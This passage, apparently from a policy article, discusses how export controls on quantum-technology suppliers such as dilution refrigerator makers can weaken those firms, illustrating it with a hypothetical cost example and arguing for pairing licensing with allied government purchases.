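### When the supplier goes out of business

A government can't use a choke point if the supplier closes or stops making the product. In The Quantum Insider's summary of their IISS analysis, Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina argue that strategically placed companies are valuable only while they are commercially viable. Export controls can weaken these companies by closing off markets, or by prompting customers who doubt that a licence will be granted to look for other suppliers.

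Large chip companies can absorb much of this. When BIS blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, roughly 18 times Bluefors's annual revenue, and still reported record sales. Other customers wanted nearly all the chips it could supply. Chip toolmakers depend more on China, but they have other large customers.

A small refrigerator maker has fewer ways to replace a lost order. A hypothetical company might sell 20 refrigerators a year at $700,000 each.

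1. Parts and labour for each refrigerator cost $420,000, which leaves $280,000 towards the company's fixed costs.
2. Twenty sales bring in $5.6 million after those expenses. Fixed costs, such as the factory and the engineers' salaries, are $5 million, so the company makes a profit of $600,000.
3. A licensing rule then costs it four Chinese orders. The remaining 16 bring in $4.48 million, and the company loses $520,000.
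4. If a government laboratory orders two refrigerators, the company roughly breaks even again.

If the company loses a fifth of its sales, its modest profit becomes a loss, but replacing half of the lost orders is enough to keep it going. The government would spend $1.4 million on the purchases and receive two refrigerators.

Bluefors has new backing from investors and isn't about to fail for lack of Chinese customers. The danger is greater for its smaller competitors and for makers of specialised parts. Yerushalmi said that his organisation has about $40 million of equipment in its fabrication facility and hopes to earn about $1 million a year from it. No private investor would accept that return, whether or not the facility had Chinese customers.

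Suppliers that lose customers because of export controls may also have to compete in other markets with the companies that replaced them. According to RUSI's commentary on China's quantum supply chain, it is only a matter of time before Chinese exports reach Europe. A Western refrigerator maker could then lose sales in China to export controls and at home to cheaper Chinese competitors. European laboratories would benefit from the lower prices, which is why the commentary describes opportunities as well as risks.

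### Licences together with support

Export licensing and public support work better together. Licensing reduces the sales of the companies whose products give a government its leverage, and public support can help make up for that loss. Without licensing, a company could use public support to expand and then sell its best equipment to China. If a government buys what its suppliers can no longer sell to China, it keeps its leverage for longer and its own researchers get the equipment.

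The strongest objection is that support can outlast its purpose. A company that depends on federal orders has reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, and officials who have put money into a modality will find it hard to admit that another has overtaken it. Yerushalmi, who favours industrial policy, cited China's heavy spending on quantum key distribution as an example of how easily governments choose badly. He thought a leading scientist's enthusiasm had drawn money into a technology of little practical value. Spreading awards across five modalities, as the Commerce Department has done, reduces the risk of backing the wrong one but means some of the money will go to designs that fail.

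Support also becomes protectionism fairly easily. A ban on Chinese lasers in military sensors has a security reason, but a ban on cheap wiring for physics students mostly protects American wiring makers from competition. If Europe and the United States also exclude each other's products, each supplier will have a smaller market, and the allies will find it harder to keep the choke points they share.

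The allies can also fund one another's companies. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) reports that an American award of up to $38 million to Diraq, an Australian company, became final in November. But most of the American money goes to American companies, while Finland gives up refrigerator sales under the common controls. The 13 governments in the Quantum Development Group could share the burden better by agreeing to buy refrigerators and lasers from whichever members had lost Chinese orders. American laboratories need Finnish refrigerators anyway, so it would be easier for Washington to have them order more than to persuade Finland to accept the losses alone.
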